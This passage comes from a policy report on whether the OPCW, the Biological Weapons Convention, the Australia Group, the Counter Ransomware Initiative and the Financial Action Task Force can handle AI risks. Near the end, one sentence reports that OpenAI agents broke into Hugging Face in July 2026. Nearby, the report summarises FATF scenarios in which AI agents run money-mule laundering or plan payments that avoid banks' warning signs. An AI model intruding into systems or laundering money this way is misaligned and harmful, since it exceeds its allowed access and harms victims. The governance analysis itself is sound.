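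Its recommendations on misuse are more modest. It proposes that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, make them aware of the treaty, and develop a list of warning signs, such as someone using an anonymous connection for sensitive requests. The OPCW can inspect chemical plants, but it has no such power over software companies and can only try to persuade them.

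This gap matters, according to the group, because a user may never buy the chemicals or touch the equipment if an AI tool plans a synthesis and a remote laboratory carries it out. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the finished weapon however it was designed, but the OPCW's inspectors have no routine way to see the design work.

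By March 2026 the OPCW's technology centre had also introduced an AI-supported system that searches publications, patents and news for useful inspection technology. Germany's deputy representative welcomed the creation of an AI adviser post (Korczynski 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). The scientific advisory board still had to formally adopt the expert report, and the Director-General had to endorse it. The OPCW has done a respectable amount of work in two years, but nearly all of it helps the organisation study or use AI, and none of it places obligations on AI developers.

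The OPCW's other work also limits how much it can take on. In Syria, where a new government has let inspectors return, 19 of the 26 questions about the country's old chemical weapons programme remain open, and more than 100 sites may need a visit. The Director-General warned that rising costs and security problems could prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026.

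### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, but no inspection body. Its permanent staff is a four-person support unit in Geneva that organises meetings, helps states with paperwork and collects the annual reports that parties have promised to submit, though only about half do.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have met in a working group since 2023 to discuss how to strengthen the treaty. One proposal is a standing mechanism to advise them on science and technology. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegations made progress in August 2026 on how often the mechanism would report, but remained divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials. They had five negotiating days left to finish their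 recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

Finding scientists for such an advisory body appears to be easier than getting the treaty's members to agree to one. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste for a two-day trial meeting on AI. They recommended continuous monitoring of AI trends that affect biology. The academies could organise the meeting, but only the treaty's members can decide to establish such a body and discuss its findings. The UN's new scientific panel on AI can't easily take on this role because its mandate excludes military uses.

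#### The American proposal to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The offer was surprising because the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, and the parties have never revived those negotiations. Trump did not explain in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it found a possible violation.

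AI could plausibly help detect illegal weapons programmes by comparing scientific publications, satellite images, trade records and the annual reports, and flagging laboratories whose purchases do not match their stated research. But many legitimate laboratories use the same equipment as a weapons programme, and illegal programmes are presumably rare, so most alarms would be false.

Suppose 10,000 laboratories worldwide could make weapons and five of them were doing so. A system that identified all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 105 alarms, and only one in 21 would be real. Inspectors would have to visit the laboratories to find out which. The OPCW conducts 200 industry inspections a year, so it could visit that many sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and does not require states to admit any.

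A false alarm would also be a public accusation against a government. States would want to know how the system reached its conclusion and whether the country that built it could influence the result. For states to trust the system, the members would therefore have to settle much of what they failed to agree on in 2001, including rules on access and on protecting company secrets. AI might make inspectors more efficient by helping them decide where to look, but they would still need an agreement that gives them access.

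Fourteen months after the speech, the treaty still had no verification system. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that in December António Guterres told the working group that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality.

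#### Toxins

Officials can also take cases involving toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), because both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention cover them. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's Director-General replied that using any toxic chemical to kill, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory, is use of a chemical weapon.

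If somebody used AI to design a new toxin, a government could take the matter to the OPCW, which has laboratories and inspectors. The OPCW doesn't cover viruses and bacteria, which can spread from person to person and worry many biologists more.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and all EU countries, but not Russia or China. Its common control lists cover chemicals, pathogens and equipment.

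The Australia Group has no laboratory or staff to test an AI model. However, licensing and technical experts from its member countries meet regularly, already discuss emerging technologies, and have experience defining biological equipment precisely. SIPRI reports that in 2025 the export-control groups managed only incremental updates to their lists, although technical discussions moved forward. Because the Australia Group's discussions are confidential, outsiders can judge its work on AI mainly from its published lists. The nearest precedent on those lists is the 2021 control on software for machines that synthesize genetic material.

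If AI were added to the list, the group's experts would have to settle practical questions with AI developers, such as whether a model's answer to a researcher abroad counts as an export of technology and who the exporter is. The OPCW's expert group cites similar concerns about remote laboratories, which can transfer both physical samples and knowledge to a customer who never visits. Licensing officers know how to judge a shipment to a named buyer, but they would need a very different system to judge millions of conversations.

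### Who should hire whom

Supporters of using existing bodies argue that these can hire people with the AI knowledge they lack. The OPCW's expert group makes a good case for this. It recommends recruiting data scientists and software engineers, and giving five to ten of the organisation's own specialists advanced training in overseeing AI, arguing that subject experts are better at spotting output that makes no scientific sense. It also notes that the IAEA's inspection department already has dedicated data scientists and software engineers.

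But most of these people would help the organisation use AI in its own work. Reading chemical declarations with software is a different job from finding out whether a frontier model can guide a novice through a dangerous synthesis. Few people can do the second job well, and an international organisation whose members pay late would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

Alternatively, AI testing bodies can hire subject experts. Britain's AI Security Institute employs chemists and biologists alongside its AI researchers, and it has agreements with companies to test their models. This makes sense for assessing what a model can do, since a biologist can question the model directly and judge its answers. But some of the necessary knowledge is secret. A national institute can get security clearances for its staff, while an international AI body would have to persuade governments to share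 their knowledge of weapons, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did after 1991.

Past cases suggest that recruiting experts is easier than securing the rights they need. The United States added two security practitioners to its Wassenaar delegation within months, but fixing the export control on intrusion software took another year after they joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency borrowed weapons experts within weeks of the 1991 Gulf War, but winning wider access for its inspectors took six years. An official should therefore give more weight to which body can enter a laboratory or test an unreleased model than to which currently has the best staff.

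The OPCW, with some additional data scientists, seems suited to handling a suspicious chemical plant, while a dangerous model seems better handled by national AI institutes that employ biologists and chemists. Several Australia Group members already have such an institute and could bring its findings to the group's meetings without waiting for a new treaty.

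## Speed and the Counter Ransomware Initiative

A forum with the right experts can still act too late. An official can measure its speed by the time to a first meeting on the problem, the time to an adopted output such as a pledge or a set of guidelines, and the time until members change what they do. One such change would be a hospital restoring its files from backups when it would otherwise have paid a ransom.

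A forum can meet quickly but be slow to change anything because each step depends on different people. A few diplomats can arrange a meeting. A joint text needs the members' consent, which officials can give fairly easily if it describes what their governments already do. Changing what happens inside a country takes ministers, legislators, regulators and company boards, most of whom were not at the meeting. Drafters who soften a text so that everyone can sign it leave the hard decisions to each country's politics, where they can take years.

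### From a pipeline attack to a pledge

In May 2021 Russian criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline and shut down much of the fuel supply to the US East Coast for a week. Five months later, on 13 October, the White House opened a two-day online meeting on ransomware (ExecutiveGov, *Anne Neuberger*). Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, had created the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which started with just over 30 members. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo later called American leadership "pivotal" in bringing them together (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative*, 2025).

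At the second summit, in Washington in November 2022, members set up an operational task force and a policy group. Lostri (2022), in *Keeping Up With Ransomware*, thought that the initiative was a good step but that it seemed to struggle to prevent future attacks.

The Counter Ransomware Initiative's best-known output began in Belfast on 19 April 2023, when officials from 17 governments and Interpol met, according to the *Joint Statement of the ICRTF and CRI Policy Pillar* (2023). New Zealand told the others that its government had decided not to pay ransoms. In CSIS's *A Discussion of the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative with DNSA Anne Neuberger* (2023), David Koh, head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, said he was stunned at first, then realised that Singapore had the same policy. Both governments strongly discouraged payment but allowed some exceptions in emergencies. New Zealand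 put the exceptions in a footnote, while Singapore put them first and so could never make a firm statement.

Koh's staff spent half a year persuading the other members. On 2 November 2023 the initiative published its members' pledge that institutions under their national governments "should not pay" ransoms (Counter Ransomware Initiative's *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023)). Koh thought this was remarkably quick for about 50 countries, and said it was possible because they all had more or less the same policy already.

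The pledge therefore required little change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Outcomes from the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2023) pointed out that the pledge was not a ban and allowed exceptions in emergencies. It also did not bind companies, so a private firm could go on paying ransoms without breaking its government's pledge. Neuberger said that American victims had paid $1.3 billion in the year to mid-2023.

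Governments have taken much longer to go further. When the pledge came out, paying a ransom was still legal in Singapore, which led the policy group with the United Kingdom. A year later, Neuberger told reporters that the United States had explored stronger steps but would not pursue them for now (CyberScoop's *What's new from this year's Counter Ransomware Initiative summit, and what's next* (2024)).

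On 3 December 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* that the British government would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and require large and medium-sized businesses to report attacks. Britain had helped write the pledge, but took 37 months to get this far. Brazil, a founding member, worked for two years on a national plan with the Organization of American States and a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. Flores Bustamante (2026) describes in *Beyond the Attack* how the task force published its recommendations in November 2026, and any new Brazilian law would come later.

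### The sharing platforms and the AI project

At the 2023 summit, members also launched two platforms for sharing information. Lithuania ran one for technical details of malicious software. Israel and the United Arab Emirates built the other, called Crystal Ball, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as a set of databases, virtual coordination tools and contact lists. The initiative hoped each member would share about one piece of information a week.

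With 50 members, that would come to about 2,600 items a year. American intelligence counted 4,506 ransomware attacks in 2023, according to The Record's *Here's what to expect from the Counter Ransomware Initiative meeting this week* (2024). So even if every member had met the target, the platforms would have carried roughly one item for every two known attacks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) states that "many" members were using the platforms by October 2024, but gives no number. A year after the launch, the task force's leaders were still working to enrol the rest.

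The AI project came out of the same summit. In the White House's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2023 Joint Statement* (2023), members listed "a project to leverage artificial intelligence to counter ransomware", which Neuberger explained two days after the summit. Criminals usually collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, and every payment is recorded on a public blockchain. To hide the trail, they split the money among many wallets, swap it for other currencies and move it through several exchanges. The project was meant to use AI to follow the money across those currencies and exchanges and identify likely laundering.

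The idea was sensible because criminals eventually have to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, usually at an exchange, and the police can ask an exchange to freeze an account. The US Treasury had also promised to share a list of wallets that ransomware gangs used, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023). That list could have given the software known examples to learn from.

But there is no public sign that the project delivered anything. The 2023 announcements did not name a country to run it, so an official who wanted to build on it would not know which government to contact. The fact sheet from the next summit, in 2024, credits France and the Netherlands with work on insurance, Switzerland and the United States with work on reporting, and Albania with work on crypto rules, but does not mention the tracing project. Police might have continued it in confidence, since they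 rarely publish how they trace money, but it is just as possible that nobody ever started it.

The initiative's other AI work was a day of talks on AI and cybersecurity at its 2024 summit, held in Washington from 30 September to 3 October. Members discussed how to track criminals' use of AI, how to use AI to make software safer, and how watermarks could help against disinformation, which has little to do with ransomware. The policy group's plans for 2025 covered ransom payments, incident reporting, insurance and security standards, but not AI. In three years, members had put AI on the agenda twice and had published no AI product.

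### After Washington stepped back

The initiative had depended heavily on the White House. According to CSIS's *Next Steps for the International Counter Ransomware Initiative*, the United States had been both its chair and its secretariat from the start, and probably no single American agency could lead work spread across the departments of justice, treasury, state and homeland security. Other countries ran the working groups, but the United States coordinated them.

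Some of that arrangement began to break down in 2025. The previous autumn, the United States had launched a fund to help members recover from attacks, and Riotta (2024) reported that the US Agency for International Development would administer it. *The Cyber Conundrum* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration then closed the agency and ended more than $175 million in cybersecurity aid. The administration also split up the State Department bureau that had been the main contact for foreign cyber officials. One employee there told Iyengar that the cuts had removed "the people who knew how to do it".

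Australia, Germany, Singapore and the United Kingdom had by then formed a steering committee. On 24 October 2025 Singapore hosted the fifth summit, the first outside the United States. The initiative now had 74 members. Nearly 150 representatives attended and endorsed guidance on protecting supply chains against ransomware (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Hosted the 5th Counter Ransomware Initiative Summit* (2025)). Members also reaffirmed their commitments in a joint statement (Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025)). The United States was still officially a co-chair, but Koh said that "almost no one from the U.S. administration came".

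Most of the cybersecurity officials Iyengar interviewed warned against too much alarm. They said new administrations always take time to settle and that practical cooperation was continuing. The summit partly supported this view, since members met and adopted new guidance with hardly any Americans present.

The sixth summit was much less ambitious. It was held behind closed doors in Singapore on 16 October 2026, from nine to five (Singapore International Cyber Week, *Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI) Summit 2026*, 2026). The 2024 meeting had taken four days. Membership had grown to 76, but for the first time the summit ended without a joint statement or even a summary from the steering committee, according to *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pérez-Alonso, 2026). Two months earlier, the American government had directed private companies to carry out offensive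 operations against cybercriminals, a policy it can pursue without the initiative (Harding, *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, 2026).

American withdrawal is a plausible explanation for the silence, but the initiative had also more than doubled in size, and Neuberger had said in 2023 that each new member makes a policy statement harder to agree on. Members had probably also reached the easy agreements already. The 2024 guidance for ransomware victims merely asked organisations to weigh their options before paying. Yet only 39 countries endorsed it at the summit (UK government's *UK and Singapore lead international action to support ransomware victims* (2024)), out of 62 members, and that was before the change of administration.

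The timing suggests that American leadership mattered most for turning an idea into an agreed text. Meetings and recruitment continued without it, but drafting a statement for more than 70 members takes enough staff to contact them all and enough influence to get responses. The steering committee managed this in 2025, though it may have been finishing work that began while the United States was still fully involved.

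### An attack on paper

An emergency tests speed differently from a summit. In October 2025, around the Singapore summit, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a tabletop exercise in which about twenty government bodies and ten private organisations spent three and a half hours talking through an invented crisis. *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise* (Flores Bustamante and Vish, 2026) describes what happened.

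In the scenario, a gang attacked several connected companies in different countries through their IT suppliers. The participants first discussed how victims would report the attacks. Then one victim prepared to pay, and the participants considered whether investigators could offer an alternative, such as a decryption tool, or trace the money. Finally, the gang moved its funds to a wallet belonging to a web-hosting provider, and the participants discussed how to shut down the services the gang relied on.

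Much of the delay came from what companies and governments asked of each other. Companies wanted technical detail that would let them block the same attack, such as how the intruders got in and what traces they left. Governments mostly wanted early warning of serious incidents, and several said they preferred a rough report now to a complete one later. But victims often got the same questions from several governments at once, sometimes from several agencies of the same government. Few explained how they would use the answers. Companies with few people to spare then sent only what the law required.

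One government partly remedied this by encouraging victims to send interim reports as an incident developed, which gave it much more useful information. The participants also recommended sharing threat assessments through existing platforms, including the malware-sharing system that Lithuania had brought to the initiative two years earlier. They still had to recommend this, which suggests that many were not doing it regularly.

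The exercise is limited as evidence. It was a discussion, so nobody measured how many hours a warning took to pass between countries, and the twenty government bodies were a minority of the membership. Still, members could remove most of the obstacles without a treaty, for instance by agreeing on a short first report that every government would accept.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

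Attackers have meanwhile become faster. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Earlier that month, the centre's chief said AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*).

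The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), which covers a report from October, is harder to interpret because a link to AI can mean anything from a well-written phishing email to an attack that software runs almost alone. The time defenders have to respond is more useful for judging a forum. In CyberScoop's *We've seen ransomware cost American lives*, former cyber leaders from the FBI and the American cyber defence agency write that attackers have cut their timelines from weeks to hours.

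At the pace the UN's scientific panel estimates, the capacity of AI agents doubled five to nine times between the ransom pledge and Britain's announcement of a ban. Neither the initiative nor any other forum can write new policy that fast. A text aimed at what AI tools could do when it was drafted would have been long out of date by the announcement.

But the British centre also found that the new attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The initiative's older advice is therefore still useful. In 2023 Koh recommended keeping backups offline, where an intruder can't lock them, and rehearsing a recovery before needing one. Both measures still work against an attack that an AI agent carries out. The initiative has no power over organisations that haven't followed this advice, so it is slow to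 spread the advice to them. When a response is needed within hours, it can help by passing on warnings.

### What the membership is worth

Supporters of the initiative mostly defend it for its reach. Elizabeth Vish, who leads the Institute for Security and Technology's international work, said that its power "is in its size", because one conversation reaches so many governments (Friedman (2025), in *Institute for Security and Technology brings together international governments to tackle ransomware*). CSIS attributes that reach to the initiative's focus on criminals, which lets countries such as India, Nigeria and Mexico join without taking sides against Russia or China. Its members have also agreed to help one another when an attack hits a government or a critical service.

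Broad membership also helps investigations. Koh noted that some of the computers criminals use are in member countries, and that police in one country sometimes have legal powers their neighbours lack. He cited the operation against the Hive ransomware gang, in which agencies from four or five countries worked together. That operation did not need a large forum's approval, but when investigators need a partner in a particular country, it helps that they have already met someone there and have that person on a contact list.

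The initiative has also changed how some governments organise themselves. Koh said it pushed Singapore's cyber, police, legal and financial agencies to work together, which they hadn't done instinctively. Jamila Akaaga Ade of Nigeria's justice ministry described a national team, run from the national security adviser's office, that copies the initiative's mix of agencies. Both officials helped lead the initiative and had reason to praise it, but the changes they described came within two years of its launch.

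Attack numbers up to 2024 support the critics. American intelligence counted 2,593 attacks in 2022, 4,506 in 2023 and 2,321 in the first half of 2024. The Record saw little sign that the initiative had crippled the criminals' business. Later figures are better. Growth in reported attacks slowed from 77% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, which American intelligence attributed to international police operations, and only about a quarter of victims were paying ransoms by the end of 2024, down from half in earlier years (Stifel (2025), in *What Cyber Policy Needs Next*). Better defences and recovery plans probably helped too, so it is impossible to say how much the initiative contributed.

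The Counter Ransomware Initiative also has a gap in its membership that faster work would not close. American officials say most ransomware perpetrators are in Russia, which isn't a member. Some members have worried that continued growth would dilute the initiative's purpose and strain its resources.

The initiative's contact lists, and the trust behind them, are probably its most valuable assets for a government that wants to warn others about a new AI-assisted attack. They are also the easiest to test. The steering committee could send every member an unannounced mock warning and record how long each took to reply. It could do this several times a year, without waiting for a summit or a joint statement.

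## Mandate creep and the financial-crime standards

The Financial Action Task Force has only about 40 members but has changed laws in nearly every country, while the Counter Ransomware Initiative has 76 members and can't make any of them act. Governments have repeatedly turned to the task force when a new threat involved money, extending its work from drug profits to terrorism, weapons programmes and cryptocurrency. Adding AI would be another extension, and the earlier ones show where such extensions tend to go wrong.

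### How the lists work

The Task Force publishes 40 recommendations on financial crime, which include criminalizing money laundering, requiring banks to check their customers, and running an office that receives reports of suspicious payments. Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), members promise to follow the recommendations and to let other members review whether they do. Nine regional bodies apply the same recommendations to countries outside the Task Force, so the network covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

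In a review, officials from other countries rate a country's laws against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and judge whether the laws work in practice. The current round of reviews began in late 2025, will last nearly six years and puts more weight on results.

A country with too many poor ratings gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, the Task Force can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan of what it must fix. The "black list" is for countries with serious failings that have not done enough to correct them. In October 2026 the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The Task Force asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply extra checks to Myanmar. At its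 meeting that month, it took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. It puts pressure on countries through banks, as the political scientist Julia Morse explains in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen their customers, and these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks must look more closely at risky customers, but it is often unclear which countries count as risky, so the list is a simple guide. Banks may then delay payments from a listed country, charge more for them or stop doing business there.

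Local banks and companies bear these costs and press their own government to change the law. In the Philippines, firms that handle the money workers abroad send home became important advocates of reform. The government has little to gain from complaining to the Task Force, because foreign banks decide for themselves how to react. The Task Force has a staff of 65, according to Zerden's *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), so it depends heavily on what banks do.

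### Morse's study of listing

In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made financing terrorism a crime. The Task Force adopted standards on it that year, but by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong laws against it. By 2015, more than 100 did. The current system of lists began in 2010, so Morse tested whether it explained the increase.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tracked when countries made financing terrorism a crime between 2010 and 2015. Her broadest model covered 132 countries, 72 of which did so. She used a Cox model, which compares how soon an event happens in different groups, and adjusted for other influences, such as how capable a state was and whether it was an American ally.

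At any given time, a listed country that lacked the law was about eight times as likely to pass it as an unlisted one. Estimates in Morse's appendix range from about six to ten times, depending on the model. After five years, almost all listed countries had a strong law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Listing also had a larger effect on countries with closer ties to international banking, as expected if banks supply the pressure.

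The result is harder to interpret because the Task Force lists countries with weak laws, not a random sample, and then tells them which laws to pass. Morse tried to correct for this by matching 12 listed countries with 12 similar unlisted ones. The matching made the two groups more alike on democracy and terrorism risk but less alike on state capacity and bank credit, so it removed only part of the problem. Still, the gap between listed and unlisted countries is so large that listing very probably sped up the passage of the laws.

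It is less certain that listed countries lose money. Morse found that lending by foreign banks fell by 14% to 25% after a listing, depending on what she controlled for. As a check, she ran the analysis on 2006–2008 as if the later listings had already happened, and found no fall. But missing data left only ten listed countries in her main lending model. When other researchers repeated it with 47 listed and 88 unlisted countries, the estimated fall was only about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that governments comply largely because they expect a listing to hurt them.

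More recent work supports Morse. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, compared money flows just before and just after the Task Force published its decisions, and used machine learning to choose which economic factors to control for. It found that grey-listing reduced inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

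A new AI body couldn't get the same results simply by publishing a list of countries with weak AI rules. Banks act on the Task Force's lists partly because their own regulators can fine them over money laundering, but no regulator fines a bank for dealing with a country that supervises its AI developers badly.

### Thirty years of expansion

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989, when the United Nations estimated the world's drug profits at $300 billion a year. FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), describes how a group of 16 members wrote the first 40 recommendations within a year. The members gave the Task Force a short mandate and renewed it several times.

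In 1996 the Financial Action Task Force extended its recommendations from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes. It did so because criminals were using the same methods to hide money from fraud or smuggling, and a bank employee who sees an unexplained deposit usually can't tell which crime it came from, rather than in response to any single event.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to a larger change. Before the end of October, the Task Force adopted special recommendations on terrorist financing. Terrorist financing is closely related to laundering, but banks have to look for something different. A launderer hides where money came from, while a terrorist's backer may have earned it legally and hides where it is going. The sums can also be small. The attacks cost an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, most of it moved by ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged.

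In 2012 the Task Force added the financing of weapons of mass destruction to its standards, in response to the programmes in Iran and North Korea. The core requirement was narrow, in that countries must freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has named. Banks can check their customers against that list, but finding the front companies that act for those on it is much harder.

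The Task Force next extended its standards to virtual assets, such as Bitcoin, in October 2018. In June 2019 it said governments should require crypto firms to obtain a licence or register, check their customers and follow the Travel Rule on naming the sender and receiver of each transfer. The G20 had called for work on crypto, and criminals were already using it to collect ransoms.

That April, ministers had also made the Task Force's mandate open-ended from 2020, after three decades of fixed terms.

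#### The spread of the crypto rules

Governments had to apply the Travel Rule, an old banking rule, to the crypto industry, which many of them did not yet supervise. Some had no licensing system for crypto firms. Even a firm that wanted to comply could be unable to, because the firm receiving the money was in a country without the rule and had no system to accept the required information.

Seven years later, 83% of surveyed jurisdictions have a Travel Rule law, up from 73% in 2025, and another 11 are working on one. There is no comparable percentage for enforcement, but FATF's July 2026 update found that many governments had yet to turn their laws into effective supervision, and that some still struggled to identify the firms they should be supervising. The 83% therefore overstates how often crypto firms pass the names on.

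Criminals have adapted in the meantime by using offshore firms and decentralised finance, in which software carries out trades without a company in the middle. Some networks have begun to issue their own stablecoins (tokens tied to an ordinary currency), designed so that authorities can't freeze them. The Task Force loses its point of control when there is no company to license.

### The costs

The expansion put pressure on charities that had done nothing wrong. The 2001 recommendations described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and some governments used this to justify tight controls on charities and critics. The Task Force removed the description in 2016. It revised the recommendation again in 2023 to clarify that countries should focus on the few organisations at real risk.

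Aid agencies had a related problem with sanctions, since banks were afraid to move money into areas where listed groups operated. The UN Security Council agreed a general exemption for humanitarian aid in December 2022. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026) reports that the Task Force added the exemption to its recommendation on terrorism sanctions in June 2026, three and a half years later.

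Banks also dropped whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. If a small country brings in little profit, leaving can cost a bank less than checking every client. Some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to serve Nauru or Vanuatu.

In October 2021 the Task Force published a summary of its own study of these effects, which described four kinds of harm: de-risking, people shut out of the banking system, undue pressure on non-profits, and governments that used the standards to curtail legal rights. It attributed much of the harm to governments and banks that applied the standards badly. This is partly fair, because the recommendations tell banks to assess each risk, not to abandon poor countries. But the lists work only because banks react to them on their own, so if the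 Task Force takes credit for the resulting pressure, it should also accept some responsibility when banks go too far.

Its defenders can point out that other rules drove banks away too. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, found that regulations introduced after the 2008 financial crisis unintentionally reduced the money available to finance trade in weaker economies. The Task Force has also, since October 2024, concentrated its listing process on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and given the poorest countries more time. In 2025 it revised its standards to encourage simpler checks where risks are low. The United Kingdom, which took over the presidency in July 2026, wants authorities and companies to do less in those cases, according to the Task Force.

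The best defence of the system would be that it reduces crime, but the evidence for this is weak. Morse found fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks in countries that had passed strong laws, but noted that those countries may also have taken other measures against terrorism. By contrast, a regression in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* suggests that terrorism was still increasing three years after a country was listed. The Task Force may choose countries where the threat is already growing, so this doesn't show that listing failed. Participants at the Vilnius summit of the GCFFC heard that firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compliance, while recorded confiscations stay small. Wired-Gov's *Beyond Integrity* (2026), a commentary published before the British presidency, argued that the mandate should change to focus on reducing crime.

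### The work on AI and deepfakes

In December 2025 FATF published a "horizon scan" of current and possible future risks from AI and deepfakes. Besides the faked identities and video calls described earlier, it included laundering scenarios, some drawn from real cases. In one, AI agents recruit and manage people who lend out their bank accounts, then spread millions of dollars a month over hundreds of these accounts in very small payments, often through gambling sites. In another, someone evading sanctions uses AI to compare many countries' laws and rank the routes that get the least scrutiny.

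Criminals can also exploit the Task Force's own publications. An AI system could read the warning signs that the Task Force publishes for banks and plan payments that show none of them. It could also search the country reviews for places with weak supervision. The Task Force has to publish much of this material because banks and governments need it.

Banks can use AI to defend themselves. In one case, a bank noticed odd payments by a company and asked for photographs of its premises. Software found that the background closely resembled a forged document from an earlier high-risk customer, which suggested that the business was fictitious.

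The study imposed no new duties. It noted that AI had no consistent or enforceable global standard, but the Task Force did not offer to write one.

The February 2026 paper on online fraud continued along the same lines, covering deepfakes alongside older methods such as phishing. Its recommended tools included a check that the name on an account matches the person a customer means to pay, and the power to suspend a payment before the money disappears. FATF reported that 156 jurisdictions, 90% of those it had assessed, regarded fraud as a major laundering risk, so members had good reason to make it a priority.

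Under the British presidency's timetable for the fraud work, the Task Force collected evidence from July to October 2026, is due to publish recommendations by February 2027, and has until June 2028 to put them into practice, according to FinTech Global's *FATF declares war on $500bn global fraud epidemic*. Its president, Giles Thomson, told AML Intelligence (2026) that it would look at what more it could do with its existing toolkit and set up a group of private companies to advise it. The Task Force had already reported in 2021 on how AI could help detect money laundering. Even counting only from the June 2025 roundtable behind the deepfake study, members are due to take three years to change their practices, which is slow compared with the pace of AI.

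### Which AI risks the standards reach

The standards cover AI risks in which a criminal has to use a regulated financial firm. These include fake customers, the proceeds of AI-assisted fraud, ransoms that a gang exchanges for ordinary money, and attempts to evade financial sanctions. The standards also cover an AI agent that makes payments from a bank account, because the bank must still know who owns the account. At Vilnius, participants called for "know your agent" controls, which would also require the bank to know whether software is giving the instructions and who is responsible for it.

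The financial-crime standards already cover the proceeds of smuggling, so a bank that handles a chip smuggler's profits may have to report them. But the bank sees invoices and payments, not the goods, and often can't tell a controlled chip from an ordinary one. Export licensing officers are better placed to check the shipment.

Other AI risks involve no payment that could reveal them. Someone can download a free model and ask it about pathogens without paying anyone. Even perfect customer checks would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Banks also cannot judge whether a model is safe to release. Governments could in theory make banks refuse loans to developers that skip safety tests, but another body would first have to write the tests and find out who had skipped them, so the Task Force would only be enforcing that body's decision.

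### A test for mandate creep

The Task Force's own mandate allows new tasks only where it has something particular to add and would not duplicate work elsewhere. This test is sensible, but nearly every new subject can pass it because most crimes involve money. Judging by the record, four stricter conditions seem warranted.

- **The same control point.** The firms that must act are already under supervision and can recognise the problem. Governments could extend the rules to other crimes in 1996 without finding a new industry to supervise, but for crypto they had to build much of the system first.
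- **The same members.** The governments that must act already belong and agree. When they don't, the Task Force has to put pressure on outsiders who had little say in the rules.
- **Added money.** Members pay for the new work and do not simply expect the same staff to do more. Each new duty also means more work in reviews of some 200 jurisdictions.
- **A review date.** Members have to decide by a set date whether to continue. Without one, those who want to stop a task need consensus to do so.

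The table applies these conditions to each step, with AI added at the end.

| Step | Same control point | Same members | Added money | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug money, 1989–90 | Starting point: banks | Starting point: 16 founders | New body | Yes, short first mandate |
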